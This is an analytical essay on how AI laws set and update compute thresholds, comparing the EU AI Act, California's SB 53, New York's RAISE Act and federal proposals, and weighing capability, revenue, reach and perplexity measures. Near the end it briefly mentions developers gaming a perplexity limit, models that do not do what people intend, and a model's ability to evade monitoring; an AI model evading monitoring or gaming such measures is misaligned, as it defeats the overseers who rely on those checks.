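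Congress also tied the size brackets that determine a company's filing fee to gross national product, and the fees themselves to consumer prices. Since 2022 the brackets have risen by about 17% and the highest fee by about 9%. An AI law could likewise use separate indexes, adjusting its compute threshold for growth in training compute and its fines for inflation.

The index is harder to copy. Government statisticians publish gross national product, and no single company can move it much, but nobody produces an official figure for frontier training compute. A regulator could create one by adding up the compute that developers report and publishing only the total, which would also keep the size of each run confidential. But the regulator would have to adjust the threshold more than once a year. A yearly adjustment works when the index moves by 6%, but with five-fold growth the threshold would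 be badly out of date by the autumn.

### A formula that starts a review

The EU's new rules for derivatives use a looser kind of automatic adjustment. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as gas or a currency. A firm whose positions exceed a clearing threshold must put certain derivatives through a central counterparty, an institution that stands between buyer and seller and limits the damage if either fails. Price rises can push a firm over the threshold even if it trades no more than before. According to the ESRB (2025), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system, the new review mechanism draws on lessons from the 2022 energy price shock.

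The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending the regulatory technical standards* (2026), adopted in July, requires the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to check seven indicators at least once a year. They include prices, volatility, inflation and the share of trades that firms already clear. If ESMA finds significant changes, it must start a review of the thresholds. These checks add to the periodic reviews that EU law has required since 2019, which ESMA's *Report on the review of the clearing thresholds under EMIR* (2022) describes.

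The indicators determine when ESMA must review the thresholds, but people still decide whether to change them. This arrangement would suit AI well, because news of a large efficiency gain is a good reason to reconsider a compute threshold but isn't enough to set a new one. An AI regulator could track the number of models above the threshold, the largest reported training run and the share of compute that goes to post-training. It could also review the threshold when a leading model uses less compute than its predecessor, as GPT-5 did.

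The EU rules don't specify how large a change has to be to count as "significant". ESMA kept the mechanism flexible after a public consultation, according to its *Final Report on draft technical standards amending EMIR clearing thresholds regime* (2026). This flexibility makes it easier for an agency to put off an unwelcome review. An AI law could instead require a review whenever the number of models above the threshold fell below 10 or rose above 20.

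A regulator can also choose a threshold by starting from the firms it wants to cover, as ESMA did when the EU changed how firms count their positions. ESMA ran simulations to find the thresholds that would capture roughly the same firms as before. It then raised its proposed threshold for commodity derivatives from €3 billion to €4 billion, partly because of price changes and inflation. ESMA could do this because it had detailed data on firms' trades. An AI regulator would need similarly complete reports of training compute, including from developers below the current threshold, to know which of them a lower threshold would cover.

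The trigger is too new to have a track record, and it can only make a review start sooner. As Regulation Tomorrow (2026) explains, Parliament and the Council can object to the derivatives rules before they take effect, just as they can object to a new compute threshold under the AI Act.

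## The case for numbers that lawmakers change rarely

Regular reviews and formulas can both change which companies a law covers without a vote by the legislature. California and New York instead wrote their threshold of 10^26 operations into statute, so changing it takes another statute.

### Certainty and control

A company can come under California's law before it has a finished model. According to *SB 53*, a September 2025 bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a "frontier developer" includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. The company therefore needs to know the threshold when training begins, and preferably months earlier, when it reserves the chips.

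Suppose a start-up begins a four-month training run of 8 × 10^25 operations in November. If the statute sets the threshold at 10^26, the start-up knows that the run alone won't bring it under the law. If an agency could lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 in January, the start-up might take on new legal duties halfway through. A fixed number still leaves some doubt, because both states also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, but the company would then cross the threshold because it chose to keep training.

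The argument about democratic control concerns who should decide which companies the state can fine. In California, civil penalties run to $1 million per violation. In July 2025, SB 53 still gave the state's Attorney General the power to redefine which developers it covered. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected in a letter quoted that month by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They wrote that the Attorney General should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who is subject to the law. They worried that bodies outside the legislature, especially ones with no expertise in AI, would redefine its scope without enough public input.

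An official with this power can lower the threshold to cover more companies if they think the law is too weak, or raise it to 10^27 and exempt most of the industry if they think it is too strict. The legislators who passed the law would have no vote on either change.

California's Attorney General is elected, so voters would have had some control. But only the Attorney General could sue under the bill, and there is a good reason to stop the official who brings the cases from also deciding whom the law covers. This objection seems stronger than the lack of expertise, which the state could fix by hiring experts.

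### How California removed the Attorney General's power

Under the July draft, the 10^26 figure would have defined a "large developer" until 1 January 2027. After that, the Attorney General would have defined the term by regulation, with updates allowed every year. If the Attorney General adopted no regulation, 10^26 would have stayed in force.

The Attorney General's power was more limited than the trade groups' word "unfettered" suggested. The Attorney General had to consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and the definition had to stay focused on well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller developers, or ones well behind the frontier, posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the Legislature a proposal and couldn't add them without new legislation, which would have made the law easier to narrow than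 to widen.

The trade groups also objected to this limit on evidentiary grounds. They argued that small companies can build dangerous models, and that a threshold based only on FLOP could soon become obsolete and force another change in the law. They accepted that a safety law needs some way to respond quickly to new capabilities. Their letter therefore supports legislative control over thresholds more than it supports leaving them unchanged.

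The trade groups also pointed out a flaw in the drafting. The Attorney General could revise the definition every year but had no duty to look at the evidence, and could have waited five years. They suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee might work better, but did not recommend one.

In September the Legislature removed the Attorney General's rulemaking power. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told a hearing that the Attorney General would "no longer have the authority to issue regulations", according to a CalMatters transcript. Instead, the state's Department of Technology would send the Legislature recommended changes each year.

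The committee's September analysis lists the fixed number among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The others include dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Because the fixed number was part of a bargain with the bill's opponents, it is weak evidence that legislators had concluded that agencies shouldn't set thresholds. Companies that disliked the bill had an obvious interest in making it hard to extend.

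California had been willing to delegate more a year earlier. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models that could update by regulation which models the bill covered. The inflation adjustment that Arnold and Bernardo criticised applied to that bill's cost threshold.

### The yearly recommendations

The replacement, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, requires the Department of Technology to assess recent evidence and recommend whether and how to update three definitions, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" to frontier developers with ample resources.

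This fixes the flaw that the trade groups found. The Attorney General could have gone years without conducting a review, but the department has to conduct one annually. When the Legislature made the review compulsory, it also took away the reviewer's power to change anything.

The department must weigh early notice, simplicity and outside verification, the three factors on which compute does well. It must also consider input from the same groups as the Attorney General would have, along with similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of California's law allow. It could presumably still reject a federal definition that left out developers the state meant to cover.

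Some of these factors favour keeping the number unchanged, since developers can most easily apply a threshold they already know. But the department also has to update the definitions as the frontier moves. Section 22757.14 doesn't specify how to balance these aims.

The committee says that the recommendations may include criteria based on a model's capabilities, not just a new number, partly because more efficient training may make compute a worse guide to catastrophic risk.

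The first recommendations are due within weeks. The State of California's *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of agency reports, showed no filing as of August 2026 and lists further due dates every January until 2039. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page has a form for public input.

Section 22757.14 doesn't require the Legislature to vote on the recommendations. The department's duties include approving and overseeing the state's IT projects, so it will probably need outside help to judge what counts as the frontier. Even if the Legislature agreed with a recommendation immediately, a statute passed in 2027 wouldn't take effect until January 2028 unless two-thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent. If recent growth continued, the largest training runs would by then be four to five times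 larger than when the department reported.

### New York's cost test

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with no mechanism for updating its definitions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 operations and had a compute cost above $100 million. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models.

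A single model of this kind would already satisfy the test for total spending, but the test mattered for distillation. The bill also covered models that a developer distilled from a frontier model, if the compute cost exceeded $5 million. A company that made only distilled models, at $9 million each, would have become a large developer with its twelfth model.

"Compute cost" meant the cost of the final training run at average published US cloud prices when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". A company with its own chips would have had to estimate the cost of renting them. As with SB 1047, a fall in cloud prices could have put a model trained with just over 10^26 operations outside the law. The design was therefore poor for legal certainty, even though the number in the statute was fixed.

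Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. New York governors can sign a bill in return for a second one, known as a chapter amendment, that makes the changes they want. This chapter amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

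The enacted text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the earlier article and defines a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold, with no cost test and no separate category for distilled models. MultiState correctly says that the amendment removes the $100 million cost test for models and the provision on distillation. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) still includes both, probably because it appeared on 2 January, four days before legislators introduced the amendment.

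The new test for large developers, $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, is much easier for a company to apply than an estimate of what its computing power would have cost to rent. Companies also now face the same thresholds in both states, which gives each legislature another reason not to change its own.

New York's duty to reconsider its definitions is weaker than California's. From January 2028, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must produce a yearly report that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any". The provision doesn't single out the definitions or list factors to weigh.

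The office can also make rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements for covered companies. But a power to implement a statute doesn't normally let an agency change a number in it, so the office can't decide which companies the law covers.

### Agency powers in federal bills

Some federal proposals would give an agency the power that California withheld. Under a model bill written by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, an Administrator could change any of the bill's technical thresholds by rule, including those that define a "high-compute AI developer" and a "major AI hardware cluster". The stated purpose is to keep protecting against major security risks as the technology changes, such as when algorithms become more efficient.

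The Administrator would have to follow the usual federal procedure, which generally means publishing a proposal and inviting comments before adopting a rule. That partly addresses the complaint about public input but not the one about scope, because the Administrator could still extend the law to companies that Congress had never considered.

The FRONTIER Act is more cautious. It would give a Commerce Department official rulemaking authority that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes as "narrow". Within 180 days, the official would have to write rules on matters such as minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licensing of outside evaluators. The bill's sponsors include Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, and it was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER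 Act*.

If the bill lets the official raise its thresholds by rule but not lower them, the official could release companies from the law but would need Congress to bring more under it. This would protect companies from surprises but would not help if more efficient training made smaller models dangerous.

| Text | Who could change the thresholds without a new statute | Limits or duties |
|---|---|---|
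| SB 53, July 2025 draft | The Attorney General | Could not add smaller developers or those well behind the frontier |
| SB 53, enacted | Nobody | Department of Technology makes recommendations every year |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | Nobody | No provision for updating |
| RAISE Act, 2026 version | Nobody | State office reports every year from 2028, with any recommended updates |
| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department official | Can raise thresholds by rule; must review them at least every two years |
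| Center for AI Policy's model bill | The Administrator | Can change any technical threshold by rule |

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would restrict officials' discretion over individual models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it arguably makes stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

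Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, though the company has promised to rewrite that part. A federal law that did this could make the thresholds in California and New York irrelevant, no matter how carefully the two states had written their rules for updating them.

### A fixed number with a changing scope

The main weakness in the case for stability is that a law's scope changes even if the number stays the same. Based on Epoch AI's count for mid-2025, months before California passed SB 53, and its projection for the start of 2027, when the first recommendations are due, the number of known models above 10^26 would grow about 15-fold without a vote or public consultation. The number of companies would grow more slowly, since one developer can train several of the models, but each new model would mean another report.

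Legislators had reason to expect this. The committee's September analysis cites a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much training compute by 2026 as models did in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. New York's law takes effect about 18 months after the legislature first approved the 10^26 threshold. If the largest training runs grow four- to five-fold a year, they would become 8 to 11 times larger in that time.

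The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition imposes unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models. A fixed threshold can gradually become too broad, and as Arnold and Bernardo pointed out, it can miss dangerous models at the same time.

This weakness does little harm to the argument from legal certainty, because a company planning a training run can still tell from the statute whether the run will cross the threshold, however many other companies have already crossed it. It does much more harm to the argument from democratic control. If the objection to the Attorney General's power was that the law could come to cover new companies without a vote, a fixed number has the same problem. A fixed number does prevent an official from favouring particular companies, but it also means that nobody has to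 decide whether the new scope makes sense.

Defenders of a fixed number could reply that legislators meant to cover every model above 10^26, however many there were, because of what such a model might do. This is a reasonable reading of New York's act. It fits California's less well, because section 22757.14 says the definitions should apply to models and developers at the frontier, and a model at the frontier in 2025 may be far behind it by 2028 but still above the threshold.

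A legislature could keep more control by setting limits within which an agency may act. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a common arrangement in which Congress writes a basic definition and an agency issues and updates a more technical one. A statute could let an agency set the threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 and require a legislative vote to go outside that range. If the agency raised the threshold as fast as the largest training runs grow, it would reach the upper limit in less than two years.

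## The case for relying less on compute

Reviews, formulas and statutes can all update a threshold, but they keep training compute as the measure. Some critics think better updating can't help for long, because training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) makes the best-known version of this argument and calls the thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Sara Hooker was then the head of Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Cohere's primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, repeats her main recommendations.

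### Hooker's arguments since 2024

Hooker's main evidence was that small models had begun to beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

Training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, though. By the 6ND formula, training Falcon on its 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, and training the small Llama on 15 trillion took about 7 × 10^23. Llama, the better model, still used less compute, but the gap was only about fivefold. Both models were well below the legal thresholds, so the comparison is weak evidence about models near 10^25 or 10^26.

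Better evidence has appeared since. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5, very likely with less training compute. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. If that total includes all the training that California and New York count, those models are not "frontier models" under either state's law. The disclosure would also give reason to doubt forecasts of how many models exceed 10^26, since forecasters have to estimate the compute of many leading models from outside the companies that train them.

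Hooker also argued that nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale, or therefore know where to put the threshold. Scaling laws reliably predict only how well a model will guess the next token, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. She allowed exceptions such as code generation, which has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. This argument has held up. When OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how well its models predict text, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) quotes the remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

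At least a few models have now crossed 10^26, so her complaint that the American threshold applied to no model in use is out of date. Her example from biology is still useful. President Biden's executive order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. A model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six but did not seem much riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training data.

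Hooker still wanted to keep compute, as one of several measures in an index. Regulators would rank models on the index and examine the top 5% to 10% each year. She compared this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so moves with wages. Her cut-off would also move automatically, but regulators would still have to choose the measures, weight them and replace any that stopped being informative. She expected a percentile to give regulators a predictable number of models to examine, but it fixes only the share. If developers released 400 models one year and 4,000 the next, the top 5% would grow from 20 models to 200.

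### How the link to capability weakens

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems such as programming tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits the shift towards this training with dramatic improvements in reasoning in OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. The shift also roughly coincides with faster progress overall. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

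Some laws, such as California's and New York's, count the compute used for reinforcement learning. But an operation used for reinforcement learning can add much more or much less ability than one used for pre-training, and a single total counts both equally.

Caputo (2025) explains that the old pattern suited regulators well because they could track which companies were enlarging their pre-training runs, predict roughly how capable the next model would be, and leave everyone else alone. Caputo saw growing evidence that this period was ending. At OpenAI, pre-training does seem to have stalled for a while. Using the company's own figures, thezvi finds little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, but a large improvement since GPT-5.3. That improvement could have come from better methods rather than more compute, so it doesn't show that the old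 pattern has returned.

Distillation weakens the link differently, because the new model learns from one that may have taken far more compute to train. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's analysis, describes a distilled model that is nearly as capable as the original but needed less than 10^25 operations because it is smaller. Whether the original's compute counts towards the new model's total depends on the accounting standard. Fine-tuning needs even less compute, typically under 1% of the amount used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

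Users can also get better answers from a trained model by letting it use more compute on each question. The model can reason at length, or produce many answers and keep the best. On the AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, using 100 times as much compute per question typically raises a model's score from about 20% to 80%.

The compute a model uses to answer a question doesn't count as training compute, and it is tiny compared with a training run. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. Using 10,000 times as much compute on one question would take 2 × 10^18 operations, one five-millionth of the European threshold.

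*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that models below a threshold could become as powerful as models above it by using more computation when they run. The gains eventually level off, and a model at GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the usual computation. The cost also rises in proportion, so few people would pay it for everyday questions, but an attacker may need only one good answer. Legislators can't easily fix this by counting computation at the time of use toward the threshold, because the total would then depend on how each customer runs the model, which a developer can't know when training starts.

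*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, also objects that thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute. That is true, but the effect is probably small except for models close to a threshold. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run already has a much stronger financial reason to economise.

### Regulating the developer

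If compute is a poor guide to which models matter, a law could instead apply to the companies that build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

This would deal with most of the problems above. A company that distilled a powerful small model, or got a better result from a smaller training run, would keep its duties because it would still be the same company. It would also know its duties before it planned a new model.

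Legislators would still have to define "large". Revenue is simple to check, but a fixed revenue threshold covers more companies as the industry grows. A company with $100 million in annual revenue that tripled its sales every year would pass California's $500 million threshold in about a year and a half, whether or not its models had become more dangerous. A threshold based on annual spending on AI research would cover a rich start-up with no sales, which a revenue threshold would miss. But it would need its own accounting standard, for instance on whether to include chips bought for customers' use, and it too would cover more companies as spending grew.

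If cheaper training eventually lets a company with 30 employees build what only the largest companies can build today, a law limited to large developers won't cover it. A threshold based on company size therefore relies on the assumption that the most dangerous models will keep coming from the biggest companies. That assumption seems reasonable for the newest capabilities but less so for capabilities that are a few years old.

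### Testing capabilities or counting users

Capability tests come closer than compute does to measuring what lawmakers care about. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop a definition for frontier-AI laws that changes over time and is based on capabilities relevant to the risks those laws address.

A threshold based on a general capability test would go out of date quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2025. The best scores have been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so a legal threshold of 150 set that month would now be about 20 points below the leading model's score.

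A threshold based on a specific danger should last longer. If lawmakers chose to cover any model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, that description would mean the same in 2030 as it does now. The tests would still need replacing, because models come to answer every question correctly, questions leak into training data, and better prompting reveals abilities that earlier testers missed. Like any test-based definition, this one would also give developers no early warning that a model will be covered.

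The number of users measures how many people a faulty model could affect. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act already uses it as one of the criteria for classifying a model as a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The JRC has studied the user criterion, which it calls "reach".

The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so the threshold is roughly one in 3,000 of them. As more businesses adopt AI, minor models will cross it, and the Commission will have to raise it by delegated act, just as it would the 10^25 compute threshold. A threshold set as a share of all business users would need less updating. Neither version would identify a dangerous model before release, or one that its developer uses only internally. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can count the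 users reliably. Reach therefore works better alongside another trigger than in place of one.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In late 2026 the leading AI companies argued publicly over another possible measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, and that a company stop at an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. He was proposing a limit on development, not a way to decide which companies a law covers, but the argument that followed produced unusually good data on how far a measure of training can track capability.

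Developers calculate perplexity from the probability p that a model gave to each token that actually came next in a text of n tokens:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity = e^L

L is the loss. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, while one that always gives it a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10.

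Eight days later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the measure as their "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies obeyed it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but objected that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal reports the numbers:

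| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection was that companies could cheat at almost no cost by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is otherwise, because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur.

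Kaplan also feared that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Alongside loss, he would track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. He fitted the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models were improving (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to the leading closed models, and companies facing a real limit would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover. So Kaplan is right that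 loss misses a lot, but on this evidence it also captures roughly half of the improvement.

A researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote in a personal post quoted by thezvi that perplexity is a much better measure than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A more efficient pre-training method lowers perplexity even if the amount of compute stays the same. But perplexity also depends on the test data and on how each company splits text into tokens, so outsiders can't easily compare scores across companies. Compute is easier to compare because an operation is the same everywhere. It is also harder to fake a lower compute total, since a cloud provider has records of the chips and hours.

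### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism, but argue that a first filter has to be cheap, available early and roughly right, and that regulators can correct its mistakes later. Heim and Koessler call compute thresholds "one tool among many" and consider it misguided to debate whether capability thresholds are better, because regulators can use both. They also want more research on "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in methods. This measure would track capability more closely, but regulators would have to keep re-estimating the adjustment.

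An older argument for compute thresholds has weakened. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 was an exception, and if McCandlish's disclosure is accurate, several Claude models probably were too.

The filter argument can still hold despite such exceptions if the law has another way to cover models below the threshold. Article 51(1)(b) of the EU AI Act provides one by letting the Commission place individual models in the systemic-risk class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Fenwick notes that Article 51(1)(a) also lets regulators use benchmarks and other technical tools, so distilling a model to below 10^25 may not remove it from the class. The Act also allows for models that the threshold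 wrongly includes, since a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

California and New York have no such route. In both states, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the definition however capable it is, and no official can add it. The criticism of compute thresholds therefore matters much more for the American laws than for the European one.

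Even in the EU, a second route can't fully make up for a compute threshold that misses models. The Commission has to find each model, gather evidence about it and reach a defensible decision, usually after the model exists, so it loses the early warning that made compute attractive. If it had to do this for one or two models a year, the threshold would still be a useful filter. If most of the leading models fell below the threshold, the Commission would in practice be running a capability-based system, even though the compute threshold remained.

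The filter is also useful only while it excludes enough models. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26 FLOP. A regulator with enough staff to examine 10 to 20 models would need a higher threshold or another way to choose among them.

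## Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time

A higher threshold would shorten the regulator's list of covered models, but it would also exempt models more capable than any the drafters had seen. Whether that matters depends on the law's purpose. If lawmakers want regulators to see the newest and least understood models, the threshold has to rise as training runs grow. If they want to catch every model that could, for example, guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the threshold has to fall, because training such a model takes less compute each year.

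### How far apart the two aims pull

Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor g each year, and the compute needed for a fixed capability shrinks by a factor a. The law starts with a threshold T. After t years, a threshold that has kept its distance from the largest run is:

T × g^t

A threshold that has held capability constant is:

T ÷ a^t

The table starts from the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and uses g = 4.5 and a = 2.83. This value of a means that the compute needed halves every eight months. Both rates are illustrative, and a is much less certain than g.

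| Years | Keeps its distance from the largest run | Holds capability constant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 13 |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 160 |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 2,000 |

The ratio between the two thresholds grows by a factor of g × a, or nearly 13, each year. Other rates would change how fast the thresholds move apart, but they will keep moving apart as long as training runs grow and methods improve.

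A regulator that leaves the threshold at 10^25 must still choose between the two aims, because after three years that number is about 91 times too low for the first and about 23 times too high for the second.

The falling threshold would soon cover ordinary models. After two years it would cover Qwen3-8B, the small open model trained with about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. After about four and a half years it would reach 10^23 FLOP, the figure the European Commission uses to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. In May 2025 Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that probably exceeded that figure. With the threshold that low, nearly every general-purpose model would be in the systemic-risk class, so the class would be of little use for choosing which models to examine.

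Lawmakers could also hold capability constant by writing the threshold in effective compute for a particular year, much as economists quote prices in 2023 dollars. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of 10^25 operations at 2023 levels of efficiency. The number in the statute would never change, but the actual number of operations needed to cross it would fall each year by the factor a. Regulators would still have to choose a performance test and use it to estimate a, and there is no agreed way to do that.

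### Why better methods help both leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the same technical progress supports both directions. They follow a developer's money through two conversions:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is spending on training compute. The function f_h converts dollars into operations, and it improves as hardware gets cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance, p, such as accuracy on a test, and it improves as algorithms get better. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

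Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences. The first, the access effect, is that more developers can reach a given level of performance because it takes less money. The second, the performance effect, is that a given amount of money buys more performance, which helps the richest developers too.

As a rough example, if algorithms improve at the rate in the table and computation gets 30% cheaper each year, the cost of a fixed capability falls to about a quarter of its previous level every year. A capability that costs $400 million today would cost about $25 million in two years, within reach of a mid-sized firm, and $1.5 million in four, within reach of a well-funded research group. But a company still spending $400 million in two years could then train a model that would have cost about $6.5 billion at the start.

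This simple version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone learns of new methods at once, and that developers use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all these assumptions. The largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret, so their lead may grow. But when a company publishes a model's parameters, others get the model's capabilities immediately, and the company can't take them back.

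The followers can also catch up if extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little. Some dangerous capabilities might have a similar ceiling. If a model can already give working instructions for a toxin, a user who wants to cause harm gains little from a better model.

The performance effect gives a legislator reason to follow the leading developers, whose models will probably be the first to show any new danger, and the access effect is a reason to keep watching a capability after it has spread. Pilz and colleagues think that oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and they want governments to prepare defences before a dangerous capability spreads. In the example, the mid-sized firm gives them two years to do so. The model is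 conceptual and has no measured rates, so a government can't use it to estimate how long it has.

### Reasons to raise the threshold

The most practical reason to raise a threshold over time is a shortage of staff. Epoch AI's median projection is 235 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Its conservative scenario, in which investment stalls after the clusters already under construction are finished, still has 61, about three times the top of the range that Erben and colleagues would have a regulator cover. This is a good argument about workload, but it has nothing to do with how dangerous the models are. A government could instead hire more evaluators, or give most models a short test and examine only a few in depth.

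Society's adaptation is a better reason to raise a threshold, because it concerns the risk itself. Erben and colleagues point out that a model may stop being risky once other AI models help defend against it or people have learned to cope with the harm. A company with a leading model might use it to find and fix software flaws before anybody with a weaker model can exploit them. Biological threats may be harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Adaptation could therefore justify a higher threshold for hacking risks several years before it justified one for biological risks, but a general compute threshold sets a single number for both.

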